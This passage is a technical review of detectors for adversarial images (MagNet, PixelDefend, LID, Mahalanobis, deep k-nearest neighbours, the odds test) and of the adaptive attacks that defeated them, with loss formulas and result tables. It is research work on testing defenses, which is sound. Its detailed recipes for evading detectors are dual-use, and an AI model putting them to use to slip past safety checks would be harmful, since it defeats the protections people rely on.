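Meng and Chen first tested MagNet against an attacker who knew the classifier but not the defense. They counted an adversarial image as handled if MagNet either flagged it or classified it correctly.

| Share handled correctly | MNIST, no defense | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defense | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
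|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 91.1% | 100% | 40.5% | 100% |
| Many-step, L-infinity | 72.0% | 100% | 11.1% | 99.9% |
| Many-step, L2 | 76.6% | 100% | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepFool | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0% | 99.5% | 0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 0% | 99.8% | 0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, fewest pixels | 0% | 92.0% | 0% | 77.5% |

For the first three attacks, the table gives results for the larger of the two perturbation sizes tested. Even at that size, the L-infinity attacks on MNIST changed each pixel by at most 0.01, when a common limit is 0.3, and the undefended classifier resisted most of them, so the Carlini-Wagner results are more informative. MagNet lowered accuracy on natural images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

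The two components stopped attacks at different levels of confidence, which Meng and Chen varied with the attack's parameter κ. The reformer corrected low-confidence examples, which lie close to the manifold, and the detectors caught high-confidence ones, which lie farther away. Protection dipped at intermediate values of κ, where the reformer had begun to fail and the detectors didn't yet work well, but it stayed above 80% on CIFAR-10.

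Meng and Chen did not claim to stop an attacker with perfect knowledge. When they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the classifier and reformer together, every adversarial image succeeded. They aimed instead to resist a limited-knowledge attacker, who lacks the defense's parameters. Borrowing the idea of a secret key from cryptography, they trained several autoencoders and had MagNet pick one at random. To keep the autoencoders different from one another, they minimized

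Σᵢ MSE(x, AEᵢ(x)) − α · Σᵢ MSE(AEᵢ(x), average of all the copies),

where MSE is the mean squared error. The second term rewards each autoencoder for differing from the average, and α, set to 0.2, controls how much this matters.

With eight autoencoders on CIFAR-10, an attack prepared for one of them nearly always succeeded when MagNet used that one. When MagNet used a different one, the classifier was right more than 90% of the time. Choosing the autoencoder at random therefore gave an accuracy of about 81%, which is seven eighths of 92%.

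This was a weak test of the defense because the attack targeted only one autoencoder and used κ = 0, the setting whose adversarial examples transfer least well between models. Meng and Chen had also removed the detectors, because the standard attack handles only one network. They did not test an attack designed to work on many autoencoders at once.

### Attacking copies of MagNet

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, ran such an attack a few months later. They did not know the defender's 16 autoencoders, so they trained their own:

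1. Train 32 substitute autoencoders to serve as reformers Rⱼ and detectors Dⱼ.
2. Set each substitute detector's threshold τⱼ so that it flags 1% of natural images, although the defender's detectors flag only 0.1%.
3. Search for an image that fools the classifier after every substitute reformer and gets past every substitute detector.
4. Submit the result to the defender's MagNet, which has different parameters.

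For a target class t, the third step minimizes

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ_c(x′) + d · ℓ_d(x′), with

ℓ_c(x′) = Σⱼ max( highest Z(Rⱼ(x′))ᵢ among classes i ≠ t, minus Z(Rⱼ(x′))ₜ ; −κ ) and

ℓ_d(x′) = Σⱼ max( Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0 ).

The first loss is the usual logit margin, summed over the reformers. The second is zero once every substitute detector accepts the image. The attack finds c and d simultaneously by binary search, with 10,000 steps of gradient descent.

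The stricter thresholds give the attacker a margin, so the image will probably still pass if the defender's detector scores it slightly higher than the substitutes do. Carlini and Wagner set κ = 1 to give the classifier loss a similar margin. Summing over 32 autoencoders also stops the attack from relying on the quirks of any single autoencoder, much as their earlier attack on dropout summed over random networks.

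| | Success rate | Mean L2 size without defense | Mean L2 size against MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

These attacks were targeted and used 1,000 images per dataset. Carlini and Wagner had not tuned the number of autoencoders, κ or the thresholds. MagNet's randomness gave little protection because autoencoders trained on the same data for the same task have similar weaknesses.

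Carlini and Wagner also attacked APE-GAN, which cleans images with a generator network instead of an autoencoder. The ordinary attack, run through the generator, always succeeded. The adversarial images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals, but the cleaned versions were 5.8 away because the generator had made faint lines in the perturbation more pronounced. An attacker can therefore use a model meant to return images to the manifold to move them farther from the originals.

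### Evading MagNet without knowing about it

MagNet's remaining claim was that it stopped attackers who were unaware of it. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested this claim in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* using EAD, the variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack that also penalizes the L1 size of the perturbation. After each gradient step, EAD restores a pixel to its original value if its total change is no larger than a constant β, and otherwise reduces the change by β. This concentrates the perturbation in the pixels that matter most for the classification.

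Lu and colleagues attacked an undefended classifier and submitted the resulting images to the same classifier protected by MagNet. At the best settings they tried, about 90% of the attacks succeeded on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% for the standard Carlini-Wagner attack. They trained their own MagNet and could not reproduce the original results, so a weaker copy may explain part of MagNet's failure on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, though, their copy stopped 90% of the standard attacks.

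Adding the two divergence detectors to strengthen MagNet on MNIST cut EAD's best success rate from 90% to 56%. Increasing the number of filters in each autoencoder layer from 3 to 256 improved protection against the standard attack but raised EAD's best success rate to 94% on both datasets. A larger autoencoder copies natural images more accurately, but it may also copy more of the perturbation.

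### Likelihood as a test

An autoencoder gives only an indirect measure of how unusual an image is. Some generative models compute a probability directly. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used PixelCNN, a network that goes through an image row by row and predicts each colour value from the ones before it. The probability of the whole image, its likelihood, is the product

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

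Song and colleagues test whether an input's likelihood is suspiciously low by ranking it against the likelihoods of the N training images. If T training images have a likelihood no higher than the input's, the p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1). With 50,000 training images, an input that is at least as likely as only 499 of them has a p-value of 1%. Unlike the two-sample tests, this test works on a single image.

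On CIFAR-10, adversarial perturbations of up to 8 brightness levels clearly lowered the likelihood PixelCNN assigned to images, although PixelCNN used no information about the attacks or the classifier. But random noise of the same size also lowered the likelihood, and the classifier still got 87% of the noisy images right. The test was detecting noise, which often comes with an attack but isn't what makes the classifier fail.

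Song and colleagues also built a purifier, PixelDefend, which changes each colour value by up to 16 levels to make the image more likely before classification. They thought a joint attack on the classifier and the generative model would be difficult, for three reasons:

- Gradients vanished when they attacked the whole purification process. Making 100 images took ten hours, and none of them fooled the system.
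- A standard gradient method usually failed to raise an image's likelihood.
- They had trained the two networks separately, so changes that raise the likelihood should have little correlation with changes that cause misclassification.

The third reason is weak, because uncorrelated directions don't conflict. An image with 3,072 colour values has enough dimensions to change in both directions at once.

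In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) confirmed the original detection result and then broke the detector. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of colour values, so lower values mean more likely images. Natural test images averaged 3.02. A threshold of 4.68 gave 1% false positives and caught 99.7% of ordinary projected gradient descent attacks on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

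For the adaptive attack, they added the negative log-likelihood to the usual loss:

J(x′) − λ · log p(x′),

where J is the true class's logit minus that of its best rival. Projected gradient descent on this sum produced images that fooled the classifier and had higher likelihoods than the natural originals. The detector caught 0% of them. Gradient descent worked because they used a version of PixelCNN whose likelihood varies smoothly with each colour value.

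They broke the purifier without using its gradients. Their method shifts the image slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, then compares the losses for the two shifted images. It averages many such comparisons to estimate the gradient. The attack reduced accuracy from 75% to about 10%.

### Why misclassified images can be likely

The likelihood p(x) depends only on the image, so it does not measure whether a particular classifier gets that image right. A detector whose threshold accepts 99% of natural images must accept many that are far less likely than average, so an attacker can lower an image's likelihood considerably without being detected. Song and colleagues noted that PixelCNN easily detects changes that make an image less likely but not those that make it more likely. Flagging images that are too likely would not help much, because an attacker could aim for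 an ordinary likelihood.

The learned distribution is also only an approximation, and gradient descent will find inputs whose likelihood it overestimates. Even a perfect model of the distribution might not be enough to detect every adversarial example. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier arguments that adversarial examples can exist within the natural distribution itself, where no test of likelihood alone could find them.

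### Generative classifiers

One response is to make classification itself depend on likelihood. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, train a model of the joint probability p(x, y) of an image x and a label y, and classify by Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x, y) / Σ p(x, y′), summed over all classes y′.

The logit for "dog" is then log p(x, dog), which should be high only if x looks like a likely picture of a dog. If the classifier labels a cat as a dog, either the picture is ambiguous or this logit is unusually low. Li and colleagues propose three tests, which reject an input if:

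- its overall likelihood p(x) is too low;
- its joint probability p(x, y) with the predicted class is too low for that class;
- its class probabilities differ too much from the average for training images of the predicted class, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

Pure generative models classify photographs poorly. Li and colleagues found that two of their models scored below 50% on CIFAR-10, so they tested the approach on an easier task, telling airplanes from frogs. To classify all ten CIFAR-10 classes, they applied the generative model to the inner-layer features of an ordinary classifier, VGG16.

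They also attacked the classifier and detector together, adding a penalty for detection with weight λ. These are the results for one of their models on MNIST, with an L-infinity limit of 0.2 and the joint-probability test. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| λ | Classifier still correct | Successful attacks detected | Attacks that fooled both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
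| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

Li and colleagues concluded that the attack could not fool the classifier and evade the detector at once, because evading the detector made the classifier more accurate. But their printed formula applies the penalty to the true class. If their code did the same, that would explain the trade-off, because the attack would have evaded the detector by raising the true class's logit, which it needed to lower to fool the classifier.

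The attack did much better on images of airplanes and frogs than this conclusion suggests. One model classified only about 30% of the attacked images correctly, and the joint-probability test detected about 1%. Li and colleagues suspected that the attack had found a "hole" near the model's manifold, where the model wrongly gave images a high probability.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the KL test together with the model that Li and colleagues had found most robust. The classifier computes each class's logit from ten random samples. This randomness made the MNIST classifier misclassify 5% to 10% of natural images on any given try. An attacker could therefore resubmit an unmodified image until the classifier got it wrong.

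To make the attack more reliable, they looked at the four terms separately and found that only one, which measures how well the model recovers the label from its samples, differed much between classes. Attacking this term alone, with 100 samples instead of ten, cut accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The detector caught only 20% of these images on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

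Minimizing the KL divergence directly was slow and didn't work. On CIFAR-10, a simpler method fooled both the classifier and the detector every time. The attacker takes a natural image xₜ from another class and minimizes

‖Φ(x′) − Φ(xₜ)‖²,

where Φ(x) stands for the VGG16 features of x. The generative model receives only these features, so if they match those of a natural dog, the model treats the image as a natural dog. Its probabilities describe features from an ordinary network, which an attacker can control with a tiny perturbation.

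On MNIST, each adversarial image succeeded only about 90% of the time because of the classifier's randomness. When Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random samples, the success rate rose to 100%.

### Reconstructing the predicted class

*DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) reconstructs an image as a member of its predicted class, whereas an autoencoder like MagNet's doesn't use the predicted label. It uses a capsule network, in which each class has a group of units, called a capsule, that outputs a vector. The vector's length shows how strongly the class is present, and its values describe features such as a digit's slant. A second network reconstructs the image from the predicted class's vector alone. If a perturbed 4 activates the capsule for 9, the second network should draw a 9, and the large difference from the input reveals the attack.

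Qin and colleagues extended this work and compared three networks by a measure equivalent to SR@5. On MNIST, all three networks had an SR@5 of 0% against projected gradient descent. Untargeted Carlini-Wagner attacks, with smaller perturbations, did better:

- 19% against the capsule network;
- 28% against a convolutional network that reconstructed from the predicted class's units;
- 63% against a convolutional network that reconstructed from the whole layer.

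Using only the predicted class's units more than halved the success rate in the convolutional networks. The method worked least well on photographs of house numbers, where L2 distance is a weaker measure of how similar two images look.

Both teams then designed attacks that also minimized the reconstruction error. These evaded the detector, but Qin and colleagues report that they fooled the classifier much less often. Success depended heavily on how similar the original and target classes looked. Many of the resulting digits resembled the target class, so a person might also read them that way, in which case the classifier has arguably not made a mistake. This is a better way for a defense to fail than MagNet's, but the evidence comes from small, simple images and from attacks by the detector's own designers.

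### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, model photographs much better than the networks of 2017 did. *DiffDefense* (2023) uses one to reconstruct the input before classification. Natural images had much smaller reconstruction errors than adversarial ones after the same number of steps. Using this error to detect adversarial images gave an AUC between 0.99 and 1 against five attacks, including projected gradient descent and AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. These attacks are designed to make a classifier fail, not to keep the reconstruction error low. MagNet also did well until an attack included its detectors in the loss.

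Better generative models may help attackers too. Zhou and colleagues note that an earlier diffusion-based detector, meant to work with any classifier and against any attack, is vulnerable to adaptive attacks that also use diffusion. Attackers can produce adversarial images with a generative model instead of adding noise to a photograph. *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) reports that even well-trained detectors perform poorly on images made by diffusion models and generative adversarial networks. These images probably lie close to the learned surface from the start, so a reconstruction or likelihood test has little to detect.

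## Detectors that measure distances in feature space

The reconstruction and likelihood detectors needed a second model to describe natural images. A detector can avoid this by reusing the classifier, whose inner layers tend to give similar values to images of the same class. The detector stores these values for the training images and measures how far a new image's values are from them. The kernel density test did this in a single layer. Three detectors from 2018 measured distances in several layers, and each did well against attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

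### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Kernel density measures how crowded the area around an image is. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points are spread evenly on a flat sheet, doubling the radius around one point takes in four times as many neighbours. In ten dimensions, it takes in 1,024 times as many. The growth rate therefore shows how many dimensions the neighbours fill.

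Ma and colleagues expect the estimated dimension to be higher around an adversarial image, because an attack can change every pixel, which pushes the image off the data manifold and leaves it with neighbours from several different groups. In one of their illustrations, a natural and an adversarial point have the same kernel density and the same average distance to their neighbours, but their estimated dimensions are 1.53 and 4.36, respectively.

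The estimate needs only the distances r₁, …, r_k from an image to its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order:

LID(x) = −1 / ( (1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ / r_k) ).

Here are two invented examples with four neighbours each.

| Distances | log(rᵢ / r_k) | Average | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.39, −0.69, −0.29, 0 | −0.59 | 1.7 |
| 3, 3.5, 3.8, 4 | −0.29, −0.13, −0.05, 0 | −0.12 | 8.5 |

The neighbours in the second row are all about equally far away. This is typical of high-dimensional spaces, where most of a ball's volume lies near its surface.

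Ma and colleagues build the detector as follows:

1. Take a batch of 100 natural images. Make an adversarial copy of each, and a copy with random noise of the same size.
2. Run all 300 images through the classifier.
3. At every layer, find each image's 20 or 30 nearest neighbours among the 100 natural images, and compute its LID from the distances between their values in that layer.
4. Train a logistic regression on the results. It gives each layer a weight and learns to separate the adversarial images from the natural and noisy ones.

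The CIFAR-10 network has 26 layers by this count, so the detector receives 26 numbers per image. The last layers separated the two kinds of image best.

The detector had an AUC of 0.99 on MNIST, 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on photographs of house numbers when it was trained and tested on the same Carlini-Wagner attack. A combination of kernel density and dropout uncertainty scored 0.95, 0.94 and 0.91. A detector trained only on the fast gradient sign method still had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.93 against four other attacks on CIFAR-10.

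Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which added the LID score to the Carlini-Wagner loss. It failed on every image when the detector used all the layers, and on at least 95.7% when it used only one. But the attack had no limit on perturbation size, so it should always have succeeded eventually. Athalye and colleagues traced the failure to the neighbour search. The gradient accounts only for the distances to the image's current neighbours, but other training images replace them as the image moves, so the attack keeps optimizing distances that no longer affect the score.

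### Higher confidence, lower detection

Athalye and colleagues bypassed the detector without attacking its neighbour search. They made high-confidence adversarial examples against the CIFAR-10 classifier alone, with an L-infinity limit of 0.015, about half the usual limit. These cut the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector flagged 3% of them and 2% of unmodified images, hardly better than flagging images at random. Athalye and colleagues tested one detector that Ma and colleagues had trained on Carlini-Wagner images and another that they trained themselves on the fast gradient sign method. Ma and colleagues had told them that they did not intend the measure as a defense.

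The original detector was trained on low-confidence examples (κ = 0), so it may only have needed better training data. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested this in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* by training a separate detector for each confidence level and another on a mixture of all levels. The table shows the share of Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10 that each detector caught.

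| Attack confidence κ | Trained on the same κ | Trained on a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% |
| 20 | 43% | 43% |
| 30 | 43% | 44% |
| 40 | 40% | 42% |

Even with the right training data, the detector missed more than half of the high-confidence examples, and training on the mixture made it perform badly on the easy ones. Its performance also depended on the type of attack. EAD, which had also evaded MagNet, evaded a detector trained on EAD examples 57% of the time at κ = 0 on CIFAR-10.

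An attacker without access to the classifier could also evade the detector. On MNIST, Lu and colleagues used a different network to generate EAD examples with κ = 40. About 98% of them fooled the target classifier, and the detector caught 31%.

A likely explanation is that low-confidence examples stop just past the boundary between two classes, where an image has neighbours from both. High-confidence examples lie further inside the target class, surrounded by its members, much like natural images. If so, high dimensionality indicates that an attack stopped early, not that the image is misclassified. Athalye and colleagues also questioned whether high dimensionality was a by-product of certain attacks.

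### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replace the neighbours with a summary of each class. Let f(x) be the values of one layer for image x. The detector stores the mean μ_c of these values for every class c, and a single covariance matrix Σ that all the classes share:

Σ = (1/N) · Σᵢ ( f(xᵢ) − μ_yᵢ )( f(xᵢ) − μ_yᵢ )ᵀ, summed over the N training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ.

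The matrix records how much each feature varies within a class, and which features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an image to the closest class is then

D(x) = min over c of ( f(x) − μ_c )ᵀ Σ⁻¹ ( f(x) − μ_c ).

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ scales each difference relative to the normal spread. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. An image that is off by 10 in the first feature has a squared distance of 1, while one that is off by 5 in the second has a squared distance of 25. Under Euclidean distance, the first image would be farther away.

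This amounts to assuming that each class's features follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of the same shape. Lee and colleagues point out that if the features do, the correct class probabilities have the form of a softmax classifier. Other distributions also give that form, so using a softmax classifier doesn't imply that the features are Gaussian, and Lee and colleagues say only that they "might" be. Their better evidence is that assigning each image to the closest class mean was about as accurate as the network's own softmax.

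They added two refinements. The first changes the image slightly before measuring it:

x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇D(x)).

The first refinement is a fast gradient sign step in reverse, which moves every input closer to its nearest class and, in tests, separated natural inputs from abnormal ones more clearly. The second computes a distance at the end of each block of layers and adds these distances using weights from a logistic regression. In a test that gave photographs of house numbers to a CIFAR-10 classifier, the two refinements together raised the share of these photographs detected from 54.5% to 96.4%, at a 5% false positive rate.

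For adversarial examples, Lee and colleagues tuned the detector either on the same attack they tested it on or only on the fast gradient sign method. The table gives the AUC for one of their CIFAR-10 classifiers, with the LID detector for comparison.

| Attack | LID, same attack | LID, fast gradient sign only | Mahalanobis, same attack | Mahalanobis, fast gradient sign only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
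| Fast gradient sign | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Many-step fast gradient sign | 0.963 | 0.954 | 0.996 | 0.989 |
| DeepFool | 0.885 | 0.719 | 0.916 | 0.781 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.822 | 0.775 | 0.958 | 0.939 |

The LID detector scored 0.82 against Carlini-Wagner here but 0.99 in Ma and colleagues' tests, so its performance depends a good deal on the network and the attack settings. The Mahalanobis result is unclear because the paper's introduction gives 95.8% as the share of Carlini-Wagner attacks caught at a 5% false positive rate, but its results give 95.8% as the AUC, which is a much weaker claim.

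These attacks all targeted the classifier alone. An attacker who knows about the detector has an easier job than with LID, because the distance to a class mean changes smoothly with the pixels and involves no neighbour search. The defender's preprocessing step already computes the gradient the attacker needs. An adaptive attack can add the detector's score to the usual loss and treat the preprocessing as if it left the image unchanged. The same kind of stand-in defeats many input-cleaning defenses.

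The formula's second weakness is that it uses the closest class at each layer, without checking that this is the class the network predicts or that it is the same class at every layer. An image can therefore stay close to the cat class in the early layers, move close to the dog class in the last one, and get a low distance at every layer. Attacks would tend to produce this pattern, because a small perturbation changes the early layers least. Detectors based on distances or densities in feature space also did poorly against Vashagh and Razavi-Far's adaptive attacks on vision-language models.

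### Deep k-nearest neighbours

In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) look for disagreement between layers. They reason that if a network classifies a panda as a school bus, the image must have started near the pandas and moved towards the buses at some layer. Their method finds the 75 training images closest to the input x at each layer and collects their labels. For a candidate class j, the nonconformity score α(x, j) is the number of these neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j.

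To judge whether a score is unusual, they compute it for a calibration set, several hundred labeled natural images held out from training. Each class then gets a p-value:

p_j(x) = the share of calibration images whose score, for their true class, is at least α(x, j).

The system predicts the class with the highest p-value and calls that value the credibility of the prediction.

In an invented example, a detector uses 75 neighbours from each of four layers, 300 in total, and 750 calibration images. For a natural image of a 3, 280 neighbours are 3s and 20 are not, so the score is 20. If 300 of the calibration images score 20 or more, the credibility is 300/750, or 40%. For an adversarial version of the image, the neighbours in the first two layers are all 3s and those in the last two are all 8s, so both classes have a score of 150. If 6 calibration images score 150 or more, the credibility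 is 0.8%.

A defender can reject inputs with low credibility. Credibility is a p-value, so a threshold of 5% should reject at most about 5% of natural images. The method needs no adversarial examples for training, and it hardly changed accuracy on natural images.

Papernot and McDaniel first tested deep k-nearest neighbours against attacks on the ordinary network. The method often classified the adversarial examples correctly, because their nearest neighbours in the early layers still came from the true class.

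| Accuracy under attack | Network alone | Deep k-nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fast gradient sign | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST, many-step fast gradient sign | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| House numbers, fast gradient sign | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| House numbers, many-step fast gradient sign | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| House numbers, Carlini-Wagner | 4.7% | 80.5% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack used κ = 0, its weakest setting for this purpose. Most of the remaining errors had a credibility below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject them, but it could also reject up to about half of natural images.

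Papernot and McDaniel also tried an adaptive attack. They changed each input until its first-layer values matched those of a "guide" image from another class, hoping that the values in later layers would then match too. This succeeded on 19.6% of digits with an L-infinity limit of 0.3, and on 70.0% of house numbers with a limit of 0.1. They argue that the successful images had become ambiguous or changed into the wrong digit, so a person might misread them too.

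### Making a neighbour search differentiable

The attacker only needs most of the neighbours to belong to the wrong class, whichever images they are. This is a much weaker requirement than matching one guide image at the first layer. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) expresses the weaker requirement as a loss that gradient descent can reduce.

A training image gets a vote if its distance to the input is below a cutoff η, the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. Otherwise it gets none. Moving the input slightly usually changes no votes, so the gradient is zero. Sitawarin and Wagner replace this sudden switch with a sigmoid, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−4u), and minimize

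Σ over layers ℓ, Σ over guide images i of wᵢ · σ( ‖f_ℓ(xᵢ) − f_ℓ(x′)‖ − η_ℓ ).

The weight wᵢ is 1 for guide images of the wrong class and −1 for those of the true class. A wrong-class guide contributes 0.88 to the sum when it is 0.5 beyond the cutoff, 0.5 when it is at the cutoff, and 0.12 when it is 0.5 inside. The slope is steepest at the cutoff, so images about to gain or lose a vote affect the attack most, and those already well inside have little effect.

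For the attack on deep k-nearest neighbours, they used 75 guides from a single wrong class, chosen because they were close to the input at the first layer. The table compares the results on MNIST with their rerun of Papernot and McDaniel's guide-image attack. Without an attack, the system had 98.8% accuracy and a mean credibility of 0.66.

| Attack | Accuracy | Mean L2 size | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
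| Guide image, L2 | 16.0% | 3.46 | 0.02 |
| Guide image, L-infinity limit 0.2 | 88.9% | 2.66 | 0.08 |
| Guide image, fixed L2 limit | 50.0% | 3.44 | 0.14 |
| Soft cutoff, L2 | 0.0% | 2.16 | 0.05 |
| Soft cutoff, L-infinity limit 0.2 | 17.4% | 3.48 | 0.10 |
| Soft cutoff, fixed L2 limit | 0.6% | 3.38 | 0.38 |

The fourth row shows how easily the attack fools the system when the only goal is a wrong answer. Those images have low credibility, so a detector would catch many of them. In the last row, where the perturbation is larger, the attack fools the system almost every time and the mean credibility rises to 0.38, well above any threshold that spares most natural images. Sitawarin and Wagner concluded that credibility cannot detect their attack without a significant loss of accuracy on natural images. They acknowledged that a few of their images, such as a 4 with its top closed, might look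 like another digit to a person.

This first version chose the guides and cutoffs once and never updated them, so it risked the same failure that had spoiled the attack on LID. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, corrected this:

1. Choose half of the guides from a nearby wrong class, to bring inside the cutoff, and half from the true class, to push outside it.
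2. Replace the sigmoid with a function that falls in proportion to the squared distance and is flat once a guide is on the correct side. This avoids the numerical problems that very large or small exponentials cause.
3. Search for the neighbours again every 10 to 100 steps, and update the guides and the cutoff.
4. Repeat the attack from several training images of other classes, and keep the closest success.

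They checked the new attack on a plain nearest-neighbour classifier that distinguishes 3s from 5s, where other methods give a reference point. With one neighbour, an exact method found the smallest possible perturbations, which had a mean size of 2.48. The mean was 2.75 for the new attack and 3.43 for the old one, so even the new attack overestimated the classifier's robustness by about 11%. With five neighbours, the exact search is impractical. The best approximate method took 44 hours and found a mean of 3.25, while the new attack found a smaller mean of 3.09 in five minutes.

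Sitawarin and Wagner then attacked three defenses that combine neighbour searches with neural networks, including deep k-nearest neighbours. All three could appear robust under a weaker attack, but none appeared more robust than an adversarially trained network under their new attack. *AdvKnn* (2019) obtains a gradient differently, using a differentiable block that approximates the distribution of the k nearest neighbours.

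### Later versions

Later detectors used the same components but combined them differently. In *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) treat detectors of this family as versions of one procedure, which computes a statistic at each layer, compares it with the values for natural images, and combines the results across layers into a single score. Their own detector uses the class labels of the nearest neighbours, as Papernot and McDaniel do, and tests whether the mix of labels is unusual for the predicted class. They trained it only on natural images and tested it against standard attacks and an adaptive attack on the inner layers.

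The LID formula averages k logarithms into one number, so very different sets of distances can give the same result. In *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2022) keep the separate term for each neighbour and train a classifier on all of them. They report almost perfect detection of standard attacks, but the original LID detector had also done well until attackers made adversarial examples that the model misclassified with higher confidence.

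Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, apply the older scores to vision-language models such as CLIP. They compare each input with a random batch of natural ones and compute one of four scores: LID, the mean distance to the ten nearest neighbours, Mahalanobis distance or kernel density. They justify this with a theorem that an adversarial input is, on average, farther from a random natural input than the unmodified original is. The proof assumes that the attack has moved the input well away from the surface where natural inputs lie, but an adaptive attacker can try to keep the input close to that surface.

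On CLIP, the scores detected ordinary attacks with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 very well. For one version of CLIP, the neighbour distance had an AUC above 0.99 on all five image collections. The scores worked less well on ALBEF, which merges image and text in a further set of layers. When the attack targeted those layers, the neighbour distance had an AUC of 0.52 on ImageNet, close to guessing.

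Hasanebrahimi and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and the detector, except for the particular batch of natural inputs the detector used for comparison. The attack maximized its usual loss minus 0.1 times the detector's score. The table gives the AUC for attacks on the image alone, in the task of matching photographs to captions.

| Model and dataset | Neighbour distance, ordinary | Neighbour distance, adaptive | LID, ordinary | LID, adaptive |
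|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (convolutional), Flickr30k | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| CLIP (convolutional), COCO | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| CLIP (transformer), Flickr30k | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| CLIP (transformer), COCO | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| ALBEF, Flickr30k | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| ALBEF, COCO | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

They conclude that GeoDetect "remains robust" in this setting and still detects attacks reliably across all the models. The results don't support this for the neighbour distance, whose AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.74. LID kept a high AUC in several cases, but on one version of CLIP it fell to 0.32, so it usually rated the adversarial images as more natural than the real ones.

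LID's better results may also be partly due to a weak attack. On Flickr30k, LID's AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.90 when the attack on ALBEF's merged layers took the detector into account. An attack that tries to lower a score should not make its images easier to detect, so the gradient was probably misleading, as it was when Ma and colleagues attacked LID in 2018. The adaptive tests on ALBEF also used smaller comparison batches, which may explain part of the change.

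## Detectors that add noise and watch the response

Some detectors compare an input with noisy copies of itself, rather than with stored values from the training images as distance-based detectors do. Feature squeezing makes a similar comparison using filters, but noise lets the detector make hundreds of random copies and average the results. Two detectors from 2019 worked this way. Their designers tested both against adaptive attacks and reported that they kept much of their protection, but within about a year other researchers had cut both detection rates to 0%.

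### The odds test

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, start from the idea that an attack fits its perturbation closely to one image, so random noise should partly undo the perturbation and move the logits back towards the true class. In their plots, adversarial images lay in a narrow cone surrounded by the true class. On CIFAR-10, an adversarial image was more than ten times closer to its original than to any other image in the dataset.

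Noise alone seldom restores the right answer. It raised the true class's probability, but on average not enough to make it the highest. The detector therefore measures how the logits move, whether or not the label changes. Let y be the predicted class and i any other class. The lead of y over i is Z(x)_y − Z(x)ᵢ, and the detector computes how much this lead shrinks under noise:

gᵢ(x) = lead over i for x − average lead over i for x + η, where η is random noise.

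Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so the detector standardizes each value against natural images:

ḡᵢ(x) = ( gᵢ(x) − μ ) / σ.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the shrinkage for natural training images of class y. Every pair of classes has its own μ, σ and threshold τ. The detector flags the input if ḡᵢ(x) reaches τ for any class i.

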